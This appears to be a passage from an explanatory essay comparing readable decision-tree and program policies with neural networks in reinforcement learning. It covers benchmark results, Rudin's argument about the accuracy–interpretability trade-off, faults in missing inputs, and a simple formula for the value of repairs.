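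The Siemens repairs fit the distinction between obstacles and abilities less clearly. After a missed strike, the robot usually froze, and the corrective movement came from weights the agent had written. The reversed edits produced the opposite movement, so the neurons weren't just triggering a recovery the policy had already learned. Zhang and colleagues also call the distinction a useful hypothesis, not a proven boundary.

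Language models have written entire controllers into small networks whose weights were all zero, so weights can hold a new skill if the editor knows what to write. Whether a nudge of a few centimetres adds a skill depends on what counts as one, since the policy's existing ability to strike or grasp may take over afterwards.

Editing is more likely to work when someone can specify the missing behaviour in terms of signals the network already computes. "If the gripper hovers above the bell, lower it" meets that condition. Reading Arabic handwriting doesn't, because nobody can write down the thousands of distinctions it requires. Picking up the flat box probably doesn't either. One blind editor got the gripper to lift it in six episodes, but the box slipped every time. The same limit appeared in Kintsugi, where the robot needed a reliable way to hold a frame in a narrow gap.

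A robot can fail a task both because it makes a wrong decision and because it lacks a skill, and an edit may fix only the decision. After the blind study, Abbas and Seraj gave the stacking editor more time, and it wrote an edit that stops the empty gripper from closing above the two stacked cubes. The number of times the gripper closed on air fell from 73 to 5, but successes rose only from 16 to 17 of 32 because the robot still couldn't place the third cube precisely.

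A rough calculation could have shown this beforehand. The unedited policy reached the third cube in 24 of the 32 episodes and succeeded in 16 of those 24, or two-thirds. If an edit had brought it to the third cube every time, the same rate would have given about 21 successes, a gain too small for a test with 64 pairs to detect reliably. Such estimates can also mislead. In one set of 64 episodes, the unedited policy got the cube into the bowl 17 times but completed the task in only 5 of those 17, which would have suggested that the banana step was too hard for it. With the distilled edit, the robot placed the cube 60 times and completed the task 55 times.

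## What readability costs in performance

Easy repair may not help much if the policy performs far worse than a neural network to begin with. The gap depends mostly on the task. Short decision trees match networks on many simple control problems and Atari games, but they do much worse at making some simulated robots walk.

### Why a short policy may score lower

A decision tree gives the same command for every state that reaches the same leaf, so a tree with 32 leaves can give at most 32 different commands. Pong needs only three (up, down and stay), but a walking robot with six motors may need far more, since even four strengths per motor make 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. A neural network can also adjust all six motors smoothly, while a tree's commands jump whenever the state crosses a threshold.

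Longer policies can do more, but they are harder to read. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling problems, includes a theorem that deeper programs make stronger policies. It still limits depth to 4, because people struggle to understand large programs.

Sometimes a good short policy exists but training doesn't find it. Yes-or-no tests give no useful gradient, and the methods that avoid this problem work better on big trees. Paleja and colleagues trained trees with 8 to 256 leaves in one of their Overcooked kitchens, and the larger trees reached higher scores.

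A readable policy also needs named inputs. A tree can test only the quantities that someone has listed, whereas a network that takes the whole screen as input can use anything shown on it.

### INTERPRETER against its oracles

Kohler and colleagues compared INTERPRETER programs of 16 to 64 nodes (about 32 leaves at the largest size) with the neural oracles the programs imitate. Programs with as few as 16 nodes could beat the oracle on classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their oracles on six of eight Atari games. Kohler and colleagues call the scores on the other two comparable, though they also write that no program matched the oracle on Tennis.

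Scores generally rose with the number of nodes, but the kind of test mattered more. Without tests on the difference between two features, no tree came close to the oracles on the Atari games, even with many nodes. Removing the step that masks constant features also lowered the scores, but part of that drop reflects the computer's memory limit, because Kohler and colleagues assigned the score of random play to runs that ran out of memory.

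On simulated robots, the programs matched the oracles for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper. This may be because a single badly timed command can make Walker2d or Hopper fall over, which ends the run, whereas the other two robots can carry on after a bad movement. Falling is a likelier explanation than the number of possible commands, which can't fully account for the difference because HalfCheetah and Walker2d have six motors each.

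A program can match its own oracle and still score well below the best policy available. The printed Pong program, which has just six tests, scores 15.5 out of 21, while INSIGHT's polynomials averaged 20.9. The two results may not be directly comparable, since Kohler and colleagues used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action.

The programs also run several times faster than the networks, which take 466 microseconds per action. This makes no practical difference in Atari games, which run at about 60 frames a second, or one every 16,700 microseconds, so even the network uses less than 3 percent of the time available. The difference could matter on a cheap chip that controls a fast machine.

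### Two leaves in the kitchen

The Overcooked trees had a clear performance deficit before anyone edited them. The table lists average team scores in simulation and, for the second kitchen, includes two handwritten strategies for comparison.

| Policy | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network | 403 | 295 |
| Handwritten, each cook works alone | – | 306 |
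| Handwritten, cooks share ingredients | – | 408 |

Paleja and colleagues trained both trees with 256 leaves, but pruning left only two leaves in the tree for the first kitchen and three in the tree for the second. Pruning therefore removed 254 of the first tree's 255 tests without changing its policy.

This can happen because all 13 features are yes-or-no values, stored as 1 and 0. If training moves a threshold to 1.2, every state takes the same branch. A test is also useless if an earlier test on the same path has already checked that feature. A useless test near the top of the tree makes half of the tree below it unreachable.

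Pruning doesn't change behaviour, so it did not cause the low scores. The large trees already acted like trees with two or three leaves. With 13 features and up to 256 leaves, they could have represented a much more detailed strategy, but training did not produce one.

The comparison with the network has other problems. Paleja and colleagues trained each tree with a single partner, but trained the network with 96 partners of varying skill. They then tested each policy with the kind of partner it had trained with, so the scores partly reflect the partners. The best strategy in the second kitchen was ordinary code written by a person. The network did slightly worse than two scripted cooks that ignore each other. At least in this kitchen, the trees fell short more because of how they were trained than because of the limits of readable policies.

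### Comparisons across many tasks

Kohler and colleagues (2025) looked for a general trade-off between performance and readability. They distilled neural oracles into trees, linear formulas and small networks on 16 tasks, then measured each policy's reward, running time and file size. They ran the best policy of each type on 100 new episodes, which reduces the risk that a high score was luck.

The researchers found that no type of policy had the best balance of readability and performance on every task. A small network had the best balance on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. Making a policy simpler did not always lower its score. On Pong, a policy had to be reasonably simple to reach the target of 14 points, perhaps because simple policies are less prone to fit noise in the training data.

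None of their policies reached the target on Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers. The small networks failed there too, so the result is better evidence about compact policies in general than about trees. Kohler and colleagues also found that the number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy would be. This follows partly from how they measured readability, because a formula with 180 inputs takes longer to compute than one with eight. Only about 400 of the 40,000 policies played Atari games, so the Atari evidence is weaker than the total suggests.

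Two studies from 2026 also find that the loss in performance varies by task. Ringer and Tokic allowed their trees up to 1,024 leaves before pruning. The table gives some of their average scores, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
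| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The Walker2d tree kept 46 percent of the network's score and varied far more from run to run, perhaps because it walked well in some runs and fell early in others. The HalfCheetah tree was consistently slower. This is puzzling because Ringer and Tokic used the distillation method of Kohler and colleagues, who matched their own HalfCheetah oracle with a much smaller program. The oracles or implementation details may differ. A single benchmark score isn't enough to determine how much performance a readable policy loses on a task.

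Pruning results are also noisy. On a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 237 with 1,024 leaves, 164 with 126 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves. The standard deviations were between 91 and 150, so some of that dip and recovery may be luck. Someone who picks the best-looking small tree from a long series should test it again on new episodes.

*ReShap* reports that trees kept 99 to 103 percent of the return of two networks on the Atari game RoadRunner, but only 46 to 82 percent on LunarLander. Its trees learn only from states that the oracle visits, without DAgger's later rounds, so they don't learn to recover from their own mistakes. This may explain some of the loss on LunarLander, where a small error can grow into a crash.

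The LunarLander results also show that copying an oracle closely doesn't guarantee a good score. One tree chose the same action as its oracle in 78 percent of states but earned only 46 percent of its oracle's return. A logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed with its oracle in 73 percent of states and earned 198 percent of its oracle's return.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

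In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people wrongly assume a readable model must be less accurate. The argument applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or number of past strokes. On such data, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Rudin also objects to unfair comparisons, such as one between the 1984 decision-tree algorithm CART and a modern neural network.

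Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models often do so well. The explanation uses the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε.

When outcomes are partly random, no model can predict them perfectly, and the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well, is large. If this set contains a complicated model and all the models that behave similarly, at least one of them is probably simple, because simple functions can approximate complicated ones. Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems and accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language, where the right answer is rarely random.

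Most simulated control tasks have little randomness, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to them. But a control task can still have many good policies, because the exact action often doesn't matter. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can stop in 10 m is safe whether it starts to brake 12, 15 or 20 m from the obstacle, so an engineer can choose a round number. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes that there are many reasonable policies for balancing a pole on a cart. When a walking robot is about to fall, far fewer actions will keep it upright.

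Rudin and colleagues report a practical test for prediction problems. If many different kinds of model perform about equally well, a simple and accurate one is more likely to exist. The 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues comes close to running this test for control. Its distilled policies almost always matched the oracle on the classic control tasks, but on average fell short on the robots and Atari games. This suggests that people looking for a simple policy that performs well will probably find one on the easy tasks, but may not on the others.

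In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that any maze with k obstacles in d dimensions has an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree with a depth of order log k + 2ᵈ. This holds if each test in the tree can use a weighted sum of the coordinates. In a two-dimensional maze, doubling the number of obstacles therefore adds only a constant to the bound on depth.

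A tree with short paths can still be large. If 1,000 obstacles required ten tests per path, the tree could have 1,024 leaves. A person could easily follow one decision but would struggle to read the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues raise a similar objection in their 2025 study, questioning whether such a tree is readable just because it is a tree.

The strongest reply to Rudin comes from tasks with raw input, such as camera images. A single pixel means little, so a tree that tests pixels would be useless to a reader. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on raw data, but argue that vision networks can be interpretable without losing accuracy, for example by comparing parts of an image with known cases. That may help a person understand a decision, but unlike the Pong program, it doesn't provide a line to edit. Rudin and colleagues also wrote that they knew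 of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that was both interpretable and high-performing.

*ReShap* avoids the problem by using an encoder network to reduce the screen to 16 numbers, which the tree then tests. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the trees matched two of the networks almost exactly. But a typical test checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 stands for. A person can follow the tree to an action without learning why that action makes sense, so they have no way to choose a better threshold. The encoder may also do most of the decision-making before the tree begins.

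Rudin's other argument is more useful for repair. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. Benchmarks that compare unedited policies don't measure such gains. The Overcooked study with human partners offers some evidence of them in control, since people who could edit the tree narrowed the network's lead in one kitchen.

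### Faults that no rule edit can reach

Some faults lie outside the readable part of a policy. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, but the list of objects may leave out the oxygen bar. A person then can't write "go up if oxygen is low", because the program has no oxygen value to test. The program could instead count the steps since the submarine last surfaced, but it would need a memory, which a policy that looks only at the current state doesn't have.

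Ms. Pac-Man has a similar problem with walls. An object detector may treat the walls as background, so the policy's input includes the ghosts and pellets but not the maze. A rule such as "move towards the nearest pellet" will steer Ms. Pac-Man into a wall whenever the pellet is on the other side. Adding more rules about ghosts and pellets won't help, because two positions can produce the same object list even though only one has an open path.

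The repair in both cases is to extend the state description. Adding the oxygen level to Seaquest's 54 features creates just 54 new differences to test, but someone has to notice that it is missing and write the code to extract it. If the oracle was trained on the same incomplete list, it needs retraining too, because otherwise the new tree will copy decisions made without the oxygen level.

INTERPRETER's masking step can also remove an input that becomes important later. In Kangaroo, the ladders don't move during training, so the program masks their coordinates and uses thresholds based on their fixed positions. If a new level put the ladders elsewhere, a person would have to correct those thresholds one by one or restore the masked inputs.

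A wrong input can be harder to spot than a missing one. Suppose a neural detector misses a diver in Seaquest. The rule that sends the submarine up with a diver on board never applies, and anyone watching would think the rule was missing or broken. Comparing the object list with the screen would reveal the fault, but fixing it means retraining or editing the detector. Kohler and colleagues took the objects from the game's memory, so their scores don't show how well the programs would do if a detector had to find the objects in the image.

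Learned object descriptions can also be unstable. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) tested a network that learns to describe objects from pixels alone. It reconstructed and predicted scenes well, even with some visual changes it had not seen in training. But its descriptions shifted when several objects interacted, which the study identifies as a main cause of unstable policy learning. In Pong, such a shift might occur as the ball meets the paddle, making a previously correct threshold wrong.

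Built-in planners, like the one that chooses the AI cook's routes in Overcooked, also hide faults that occur between the decision and the movement. That planner is ordinary, readable code, but the editor that participants used didn't show it.

### The score after repair

A simple comparison adds the expected benefit of repairs to the starting score:

V = S + n(pG − C).

S is the score before any repair, and n is the number of faults that someone tries to fix. For each attempt, p is the chance of finding and correcting the fault, G is the number of points gained if that succeeds, and C is the number of points deducted for staff time, testing and any damage to other behaviour. The score should measure the intended goal, so in Seaquest it would have to count rescued divers.

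The numbers in the table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Policy and repair method | S | p | G | C | Added per attempt | V after 1 | V after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, edited by hand | 60 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 68 | 92 |
| Network, retrained | 70 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 73 | 82 |
| Network, weights edited by a language model | 70 | 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 74 | 86 |

With one fault, either network is the better choice. The tree matches the retrained network after two attempts and scores higher than both networks after three. If the tree and the network start with the same score, as they roughly did on most of the Atari games, the tree scores higher from the first repair onward. On a task like Walker2d, where Ringer and Tokic's tree kept 46 percent of the network's score, the tree would start at about 32 instead of 60. It would need ten repairs to overtake the network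 with edited weights, and a walking robot probably doesn't have ten faults that a person could fix by changing a rule.

When a repair removes a shortcut, G depends on how likely the situation is to change. In the Pong program, replacing the enemy's height with the ball's gains nothing while the enemy keeps following the ball. If there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy will behave differently, and the unrepaired policy would then lose 50 points, the repair saves 10 points on average.

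Faults outside the rules can reverse the result. Suppose half of the faults come from missing inputs or the object detector, which editing the tree can't fix. The tree's p falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and each attempt adds 3.5 points instead of 8. If weight edits can fix those faults too and still add 4 points each, the tree never catches up.
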